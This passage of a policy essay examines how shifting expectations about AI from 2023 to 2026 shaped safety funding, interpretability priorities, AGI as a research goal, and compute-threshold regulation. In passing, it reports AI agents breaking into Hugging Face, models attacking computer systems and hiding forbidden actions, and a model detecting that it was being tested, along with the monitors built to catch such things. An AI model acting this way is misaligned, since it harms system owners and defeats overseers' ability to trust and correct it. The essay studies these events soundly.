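Todd's results mean that much of the rise in expectations during 2025 and 2026 was a correction, because people had expected too little. Hinton's change of mind in 2023 was also a correction. Earlier falls were corrections too, since funders had good reason to expect less from machine translation after 1966 and from expert systems after 1987. The fall in August 2025 was different, because anyone who concluded from GPT-5 that AI had stalled went from one mistaken view to another.

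Todd's scoring has limits. Eighteen months of unusually fast progress favours whoever expected the most, just as the 1970s favoured the sceptics. Todd could reach the opposite verdict on the next 18 months, and OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn is a small reminder of this possibility. More importantly, he scored forecasts of capability, revenue and similar measures, which are about how fast AI will advance, not whether it will be good for people. The rise of extinction talk in September 2026 reflected both a well-supported change of view about speed and a greater emphasis on danger, which nobody can score yet.

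By the same test, relaxing the recombinant DNA rules after the Falmouth workshop was at least partly a correction. As fears of grey goo receded, people came to see free-roaming replicators more accurately, but many also became more certain than the evidence allowed that Drexler's factories were impossible.

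## Effects on research priorities

If much of the rise in expectations during 2025 and 2026 corrected earlier underestimates, people had good reason to move some money and staff to work on the dangers of powerful AI. Such a shift distorts research priorities only if the evidence didn't justify it, and it does the most harm when it leaves too few resources for other work or continues after people have abandoned the belief behind it. Swings in opinion have deprived promising research of money before. Neural networks were underfunded for years before they proved useful, and Drexler's molecular manufacturing never got a research programme large enough to show whether it would work.

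### Who paid for what, 2023 to 2026

Much of the AI safety research outside companies depends on a few charitable funders. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Longterm Wiki, a reference site whose entries AI models check against other web pages, estimates its 2023 AI safety spending at about $46 million. Manifund, a small funder that keeps a running list of the others, counts $409 million for 2025 and expects about $1 billion for 2026.

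| Funder | AI safety grants, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| All funders on the list | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion |

Spending has clearly risen a great deal, but these numbers are too inconsistent for a precise growth rate. The figures for 2023 and 2025 come from different counts, and the 2025 count covers only grants that Coefficient Giving has made public. Some money is counted twice because one funder passes it to another, and the 2026 column lists only plans. By one estimate from inside the field, only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide where all this money goes.

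Funding for work on bias, surveillance and other present harms is harder to add up, because it comes from many sources under many names. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. In October 2025 a group that included several of the same foundations pledged $500 million over five years. Foundations would have spent some of this money anyway. But the pledges suggest funding for work on present harms grew during the years of extinction warnings, though probably much more slowly than funding for safety.

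Neither total includes what AI companies spend on themselves. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received its share. Jan Leike, who had led the team, said when he resigned that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI made the promise about five weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, when such promises were popular, and nobody outside the company could enforce it.

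In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a regular measure of how the company divides its computing power. Such a measure would be a better guide to a laboratory's priorities than its statements, but a series that starts in 2026 can't show how earlier swings in expectations affected those priorities.

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2% of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety, although their number roughly quadrupled in that time. The share depends on how safety is defined, and the count ends just as ChatGPT appeared. Still, it shows that safety was a tiny part of the field when the warnings of 2023 began, so it could have crowded out little other research at that point.

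### Do warnings of extinction distract?

Two days after Dario Amodei's September essay, The Intercept published *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), which argued that talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. Lennard declined to guess whether the executives believed their own warnings. She objected that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and salvation leaves out data centres and AI in warfare while the executives grow rich. She also found the timing suspicious, because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

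*Nature* had made a similar complaint in a June 2023 editorial, which told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A House of Lords committee later said that exaggerated fears for human survival must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, although it did not rule out catastrophe. Ball called the extinction talk a distraction on the same day as Lennard. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related objection about rich countries, which it says can work at "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", much of it in poorer countries.

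The claim that talk of extinction diverts attention and money from present harms assumes that both are limited and that talk of extinction uses some of them. Few people would dispute either assumption. The disputed assumption is that this attention and money would otherwise have gone to present harms. They might instead come from other charitable causes, from donors who would have given nothing, or from people who were not thinking about AI at all.

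Lennard's own evidence fits poorly with this premise. The opposition to data centres and classroom AI that she describes grew during the same year as the extinction warnings, and it continued after September. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. The two worries also don't divide people neatly into camps. On the day Lennard's article appeared, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of The Nation, another left-wing publication, to be afraid and to "regulate aggressively".

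Defenders of the warnings also reject the idea that speculative dangers should be addressed only after more certain ones. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to spend something on extinction risk, but it doesn't settle how much to spend or whose budget the money should come from.

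### What the headlines did to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

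Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. The first read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity. The second read five about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, the third read five about benefits, and the control group read none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how serious it would be.

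The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read the extinction headlines. The adjusted *p* is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction a few would probably have looked significant by luck. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

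| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
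| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. They did not reliably reduce people's other worries, and in the first study they also raised concern about immediate harm. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result supports the distraction claim. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated immediate harms as 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale, a result that only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study found a small change in the other direction. I would not base a theory on the second study, but the article's title is firmer than its results, which show no consistent evidence of distraction. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does "not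 automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

The experiments also tested only a few minutes of reading, and years of coverage might work differently. Ratings don't force a choice either, since a person can give two dangers nine out of ten. But other research gives little reason to think that extinction dominates public concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for campaigning or communications groups, tested messages on the public and concluded that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern than warnings about extinction.

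Readers can worry about a second danger without worrying less about the first, but a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on both.

Global health is the field most likely to have lost money to AI safety. Up to 2024, about 12% of Coefficient Giving's grants went to AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*. In 2025 the share was probably around 40%. A tally that year of grants by effective altruists, who try to direct charity to where it does most good, suggested that AI was starting to draw funding away from global health, though its 2025 figures were rough. If so, patients in poor countries were more likely to have lost out than researchers studying biased algorithms.

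Cuts to work on present harms usually had other causes. Microsoft dismissed its ethics and society team in March 2023 while hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its products, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. The US National Science Foundation began cancelling grants on diversity and misinformation in April 2025 because the Trump administration objected to the subjects.

Optimism about AI can lead people to neglect ethics, as fear can. For *Beyond the hype* (2023), De Togni, Erikainen and colleagues interviewed 30 scientists, clinicians and others in 2020 about AI and robots in health care. Some said that high expectations drew attention from existing ethical problems, and a senior data scientist blamed the rush to adopt AI for a "tremendous amount of poorly designed systems". Yet many interviewees also used the hype to attract investment. *Social Dynamics of Expectations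 and Expertise*, a study of a humanitarian organisation, likewise found that optimistic visions of AI brought specialists together while hiding how much they disagreed.

### The institutes change their names

Governments changed their research as well as their summit announcements. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 from a task force that had £100 million in funding. The American institute of the same name was much smaller, with Congress allowing it up to $10 million in 2024.

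On 14 February 2025, three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In March, *Wired* reported that the American institute had sent its outside partners new instructions, which dropped mentions of "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and added a request to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". In June the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

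No discovery in those months showed that unfair algorithms mattered less. The change in wording followed a change in politics, so on the evidence test it looks like distortion. But the British institute kept most of its work on severe risks. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend, and in December 2026 it was still publishing tests of the most capable models.

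This case counts against the simple version of the distraction claim, because governments dropped fairness while turning away from talk of catastrophe. A defender could answer that fairness was easy to cut because it had never had a secure place in an institute founded to deal with catastrophe. That may be true of Britain, but in America the administration dropped "safety" and "fairness" from the instructions together.

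American policy has since partly reversed. In October 2026 a new official body, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting and commissioned a report on AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Hashim and Irwin's summary of the meeting does not mention fairness.

### General intelligence as the goal

Expectations also influence research by defining success. Many laboratories aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person across most kinds of thinking. This goal attracts money. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that a 2025 investment deal valuing OpenAI at $300 billion had the explicit aim of funding AGI research.

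*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field should give up this goal and that the term creates an illusion of agreement. The sixteen researchers who wrote it include Margaret Mitchell and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who had objected to the pause letter in 2023. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but in 2023 the company reportedly agreed with Microsoft that it would have achieved AGI when its systems could earn at least $100 billion in profits. A research team can't plan experiments around a goal with two such different definitions.

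The paper describes five other traps. A vague goal encourages bad science, because an experiment can't fail if nobody has specified what would count as failure. It makes value judgments, such as whether economic output is what matters, look like technical choices. Researchers may adopt it because of luck or incentives, as when industry invested in expert systems while most people neglected neural networks. The promise of a general tool also lets developers put off deciding what the tool is for. The goal shuts people out, since it requires computing power that few universities can afford and invites computer scientists to claim expertise in other fields.

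They recommend pursuing many specific goals, spreading computing power more evenly among them, and including other disciplines and the people whom the technology affects. They admit that the field might instead be able to keep AGI as its goal and define it better. But they think that people want AGI because it is a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and that no definition will stop the word from attracting utopian and dystopian fantasies.

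In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to define AGI better, as matching the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and Gary Marcus disagree about a good deal but all co-wrote the paper, which suggests that the lack of consensus on a definition can be partly resolved.

Others want to change the goal of AI research. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that people are not general either. They say Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and that an ordinary computer program plays far better. They would aim for systems that quickly learn to beat people at any important task, and judge progress by how fast a system learns. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have answered that this confuses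 general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of these, so in practice people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Each side is right about different things, but their disagreement matters less than where funding would go under the new goal. Yann LeCun, a co-author of the paper, has long favoured systems that build an internal model of the world, and the paper concludes that the new goal points towards such systems. The paper also replaces one overarching goal with another, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would presumably dislike.

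The argument that specialised systems will outperform general ones has weakened since, because general models have improved greatly at mathematics and software, two subjects in which people once expected to need specialised programs. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects only to pursuing AGI directly before the abilities it depends on exist, and describes its position as "anti-shortcut". That worry was reasonable, but it gets harder to defend with each year of progress. Progress has done less to weaken questions about purpose. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) asks funders to explain why general intelligence is worth having, a question that no model capability can answer.

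Whether the goal of building general AI distorted research depends on what investors would have done without it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want computing power shared among many aims, but most of it belongs to companies that bought it to build general models. Without the prospect of such models, investors might have spent the money on something other than AI. The loss is clearer in talent and university research, where students and grant committees do choose among AI projects.

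### Work that pays off within 18 months

Expecting AGI soon also changes which research seems worth starting. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction. The team studies what happens inside neural networks. Its main aim had been to understand models completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. It now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic science on how models think.

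Lindsey's team wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, for reasons that have little to do with optimism or pessimism about AI. Safety researchers have mostly watched models from outside, reading their answers and written reasoning. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is a less reliable guide than that of an earlier model. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. A complete account of how models work has proved difficult. Anthropic's monitors already use tools that translate internal activity into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

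Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and their colleagues said they had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems they could solve directly and test. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said one influence was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested. Many insiders were sceptical about AI's prospects at the time, so fear of imminent catastrophe can't fully explain either team's decision.

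A forecast can still change which research takes priority. Suppose a research programme is useful only if it finishes before AI becomes too powerful to study safely, and that AI has the same chance of reaching that point each year. The table uses made-up odds to show the programme's chance of finishing in time.

| Time needed | If the yearly chance is 5% | If the yearly chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|
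| 18 months | 93% | 72% |
| 5 years | 77% | 33% |
| 10 years | 60% | 11% |

If each year brings a 5% chance that transformative AI will arrive and make unfinished research obsolete, a ten-year programme would need to be about one and a half times as valuable when completed as an 18-month one to be equally worthwhile. At 20% a year, it would need to be nearly seven times as valuable. A researcher who becomes more alarmed about how soon transformative AI will arrive can therefore sensibly abandon a long project without learning anything new about the project itself.

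If the forecast is wrong, much may be lost. Amodei had argued in an earlier essay that researchers might succeed in understanding AI systems before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful, and this was the hope behind the longer programme. When two leading teams give up the same aim within a year, few others have the models and computers to carry on. Anthropic's decision looks justified on the evidence Lindsey cites, but a funder with a longer horizon, such as a government, would have good reason to pay for the slower work.

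The decision also makes future and present harms harder to separate. A team that began with a long-term concern about AI now spends much of its time on misbehaviour that has already happened.

### Research that alarm paid for

Some AI safety research would probably not exist if nobody had been afraid of AI. The Bletchley summit led to a British institute that tests models the public can't see. Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped to investigate the agents that broke into Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Companies have little reason to pay outsiders to publish their failures, and people who study bias in today's products would not normally have prepared for a swarm of escaped agents. Fear of grey goo similarly helped to bring about research on nanoparticles, but AI safety researchers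 were working on the danger they had feared from the start.

The alarm of 2023 was only one cause of this safety work. Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety years before ChatGPT, and companies would have done some of it anyway, because customers don't want software that attacks other people's computers.

The next wave of charitable funding depends on optimism about AI companies because it relies on the share listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Stan estimates it at $40 billion a year, more than twenty times what Manifund expects for 2026. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the two listings to create the world's largest charities. Only part of the money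 will go to AI safety, but even a small part would transform the field.

Lennard said that the people who profit from AI and those who profit from investment in AI safety are likely to be the same. The pledges partly support her point, since funding for many of the researchers who are supposed to check the laboratories will depend on the value of the laboratories' shares. Independent grant-makers reduce this problem but do not remove it, because their donors are often heavily invested in AI as well.

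Safety research would also be vulnerable to a crash. The first question in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), a list written for a strategy meeting, is how likely the leading laboratories are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter cited an AI model's estimate of 10% and thought the true figure might be higher. Another suggested that safety funding would matter less if AI stalled. That is plausible for work on superintelligence, but less so for work on systems already in use, which would keep running in hospitals, banks and armies after their makers' shares had fallen.

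## Effects on regulation

Between 2023 and 2026, swings in elite opinion about AI affected regulation in four ways. Governments wrote some rules at the height of an alarm, and dropped or postponed others once the alarm had passed. Companies made voluntary commitments where governments might otherwise have passed laws. People with opposing views of AI blocked each other in Congress, so it passed no general law on the most capable models.

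A rule that changes with the mood about AI may still be sound. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's AI law first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. One sensible answer is to write rules early and revise them as evidence arrives, as American officials did with the recombinant DNA rules from 1978. Alarm can also be useful for getting a subject onto the agenda, because legislators have little time and most subjects never reach a vote. Each change should therefore be judged by what people had learned by the time they made it.

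### Rules written in alarm

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, which instructed federal agencies without needing a vote in Congress. The order used a 1950 law on defence production to make companies tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) and share the results of their safety tests. Ten thousand chips, each doing a quadrillion useful operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. Outside researchers estimated that GPT-4, the strongest model on sale, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the threshold was about five times that amount.

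Officials counted the operations used in training because scale seemed to track ability. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, had found that language models get steadily better at predicting text as their makers add computing power and data, and that the improvement can be forecast. Nobody in 2023 could measure how dangerous a model would be before it existed, but its makers knew roughly how many operations they planned to use, so they could warn officials in time to act. Biden meant the threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a stopgap until the Commerce Department set better conditions.

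The European Union added rules for general-purpose models to its AI Act only after ChatGPT came out. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted systems by use, with strict duties for uses such as hiring and policing, and had no chapter on general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to leave these models to codes of conduct, but negotiators agreed on binding duties the next month. Under the final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its maker has to assess and reduce that risk. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

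The alarm of 2023 probably helped the new chapter pass, but the chapter also filled a gap in the 2021 draft, which had overlooked the kind of AI that most people would soon use. ChatGPT was good evidence of the omission.

In California, state senator Scott Wiener proposed a stricter law, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers' duties would have included safety tests, yearly outside audits and keeping the ability to shut a model down promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Eight of California's members of Congress opposed the bill. Both chambers passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as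 dangerous.

Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice, which they gave in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Wiener then revised another bill, SB 53, based on their recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). According to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

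SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report critical safety incidents and, according to the National Law Review, publish a transparency report with each new model above that threshold. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A California Assembly analysis describes these as risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law requires companies to explain their precautions but sets no standard for the precautions to meet.

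New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's.

### The life of a number

Biden's stopgap outlived his order, because legislators copied it.

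| Rule | Line, in training operations | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | 10²⁶, and a cost above $100 million | Newsom vetoed it |
| New York's RAISE Act, first version, June 2025 | 10²⁶, and a cost above $100 million | Hochul signed an amended version |
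| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| Draft federal bill, October 2026 | 10²⁵ | Circulating in Congress |

In section 22757.14 of the *Business and Professions Code*, California's legislators listed what they wanted from any new definition of a frontier model. A company should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover it, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check the answer. A threshold based on the number of operations used in training appeared to meet these criteria. An opinion piece by the Reason Foundation, *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, praised the threshold for keeping the law's scope clear.

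Kaplan's figures of 4 December 2026 weakened the case for the 10²⁶-operation threshold. Most of that year's Claude releases fell below it, including some that had advanced the frontier. Many had taken "considerably less", as the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) quotes in *backslashN's Shortform*. A colleague of Kaplan's added that the figure covered reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. This matters in California, where the count also includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

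SB 53 would still cover Anthropic if it has trained even one model above the 10²⁶ threshold. Kaplan wrote of "most" models, and one reply to backslashN suggests that the strongest, such as Mythos and Fable, may well exceed it. But a Claude model below the threshold could be among the best in the world and require no transparency report. This may change little at Anthropic, which publishes long reports on its models anyway. The gap would matter more with a company that kept all its models under the threshold and preferred to publish nothing.

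Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. So outsiders could not reliably check a model's compute, although outside verification was one of the legislators' requirements. A regulator who relied on published estimates would have believed that the law covered models it didn't.

Regulators could lower the computing-power threshold, but they would have to keep lowering it. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later. Each cut to the threshold would also bring smaller companies under the rules, because good methods eventually spread to them.

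In October 2026, David Sacks said that a bill drafted by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he repeated the objection on 30 November and put leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold. Kaplan's figures, which appeared four days later, showed that most Claude models were far below 10²⁷, so raising the threshold to that level would have excluded them.

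A revenue test like California's would spare small firms most of the burden, however many operations they used to train a model. It would also spare a small company that found a cheap way to build something dangerous, which is close to the case that worried Newsom in 2024. Another option is to look at a company's total spending on computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Regulators could tell from this spending that Anthropic was a leading laboratory without knowing how efficiently it had trained any one model.

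The figures also pose a problem for proposals to slow AI by treaty, many of which depend on inspecting large clusters of chips, on the assumption that dangerous models need them. BackslashN worries that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough, or may already be. Monitoring large clusters might still slow the companies that discover new methods, since discovery takes many experiments, but it would do less to stop others from copying those methods.

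I think the original number was a reasonable guess in 2023 rather than a distortion, and Biden planned for officials to replace it. Copying it into law in 2025 is harder to defend, because DeepSeek had already shown that strong models were getting cheap. California's legislators did at least expect the definition to age, and they required the state's Department of Technology to review it every year and recommend changes. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. That deadline left the department four weeks to consider what Kaplan had disclosed. The department can only advise, whereas SB 1047 would have had a state agency update the definition by regulation, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. The EU's Act, as adopted, lets the Commission change the Act's number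 and designate a model that falls below it.

### Rules dropped when the mood turned

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed his own, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The Republican Party had promised the repeal the previous summer, so it was not a response to a new discovery. Biden had created the reporting duty by executive order, so Trump could end it the same way.

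Biden's rule covered very few companies and mainly required them to share information, which is a small burden when a model turns out to be harmless. A supporter of the repeal could still point out that two years had passed without the disaster some people had feared. But by December 2026 Trump's officials had come to support much stronger control. A Senate bill called the MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company could release an advanced model, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. The records that Biden's rule would have produced might have helped those officials to decide.

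Britain's Labour Party won the July 2024 election on a promise of binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. By mid-2025, ministers had delayed the bill, which was still unwritten, by at least a year, and newspapers reported that they wanted to align with Washington. Nothing suggests that they had learned the models were safer. The delay left the country's AI Security Institute without a legal right to see models, so it could test them only with the companies' cooperation.

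The European case is more mixed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It also proposed a later date, August 2028, for AI built into products such as medical devices. Business leaders had asked for more time, and politicians were worried that Europe was falling behind. The Commission also acted because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready, which justified part of the delay.

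The proposal did not change the duties for general-purpose models, which legislators had added during the alarm about powerful AI and which had already begun to apply. But it could delay protections against unfair hiring systems, a harm that critics of the alarm call more urgent. This weakly supports the claim that the alarm distracts from such harms, but the missing standards explain the difference better than any loss of interest in fairness.

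Trump's allies also tried to remove the states' rules. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into his main spending bill. Government Technology reported that the bill was under debate when California's experts published their advice. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Moses, writing in November 2026, says its targets include California's laws.

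Members of Congress have since moved the other way. In December 2026 Congress was considering three serious bills on the most capable models, none of which would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The earlier ban would have stopped states from responding for ten years, although the mood that prompted it lasted less than two years.

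### Promises in place of a law

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Trump signed an accord with six technology executives at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list them as Amodei, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The accord's four voluntary steps included "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to judge whether they worked, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

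The officials announced no way of enforcing any of this. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Duball covers both stories in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If the *Times* report is right, it gives reason to doubt internal controls and to value the outside auditor, although an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has reasons to be lenient.

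A federal law was unlikely in September 2026, since Trump opposed one and Duball describes Congress as at an impasse. The accord therefore seems unlikely to have been an attempt by the companies to forestall legislation, as the biologists of 1975 had hoped to do. The signatories also disagreed about legislation. Huang thought no new laws were necessary and Amodei was asking for one, though they all signed a text stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. State regulation was a more serious threat, since Newsom had ordered his agencies eleven days before the accord to prepare recommendations on mandatory verification and kill switches, but the accord did nothing to stop the states.

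Trump probably had more to gain from the accord than the companies did. It let him respond to public alarm, five weeks before congressional elections, without supporting a law.

Voluntary promises don't always prevent regulation. In July 2023 seven AI companies promised Biden's White House that they would test their models before release, and his executive order followed about three months later. Something similar may have begun in 2026. In September the leading developers promised to bring in external safety auditors, and by December, according to Hashim and colleagues, the Super Intelligence Force had given them until the 31st to do so. This is a fast version of van Lente's promise-requirement cycle.

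### Opposed stories and no statute

In *Washington's AI paralysis*, published two days after Amodei's September essay, Basu (2026) judged that agreement on federal AI regulation was almost unimaginable that year, and probably until early 2029, whoever won Congress. Trump wanted to build faster and regulate less. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Between these positions, Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were working on a narrower plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. House speaker Mike Johnson said he would bring members back to vote "if we had the solution".

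Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, offer an explanation for this kind of deadlock. They compared three manifestos, one from each main camp. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns of extinction, Marc Andreessen promises abundance, and Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, concentrates on present injustice. They asked of each text what future it describes, who wins and loses, what role science plays, and how much people can still change.

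One analysis found that the Institute, Andreessen and DAIR all treat the future as largely settled unless people adopt one drastic remedy. The Institute's remedy is a worldwide off switch, Andreessen's is free markets, and DAIR's is a transfer of power to the communities that technology affects. A person who accepts any of these views will find ordinary regulation, such as reporting duties and regular reviews, hard to take seriously. It looks too weak to someone who expects extinction and harmful to someone who expects abundance.

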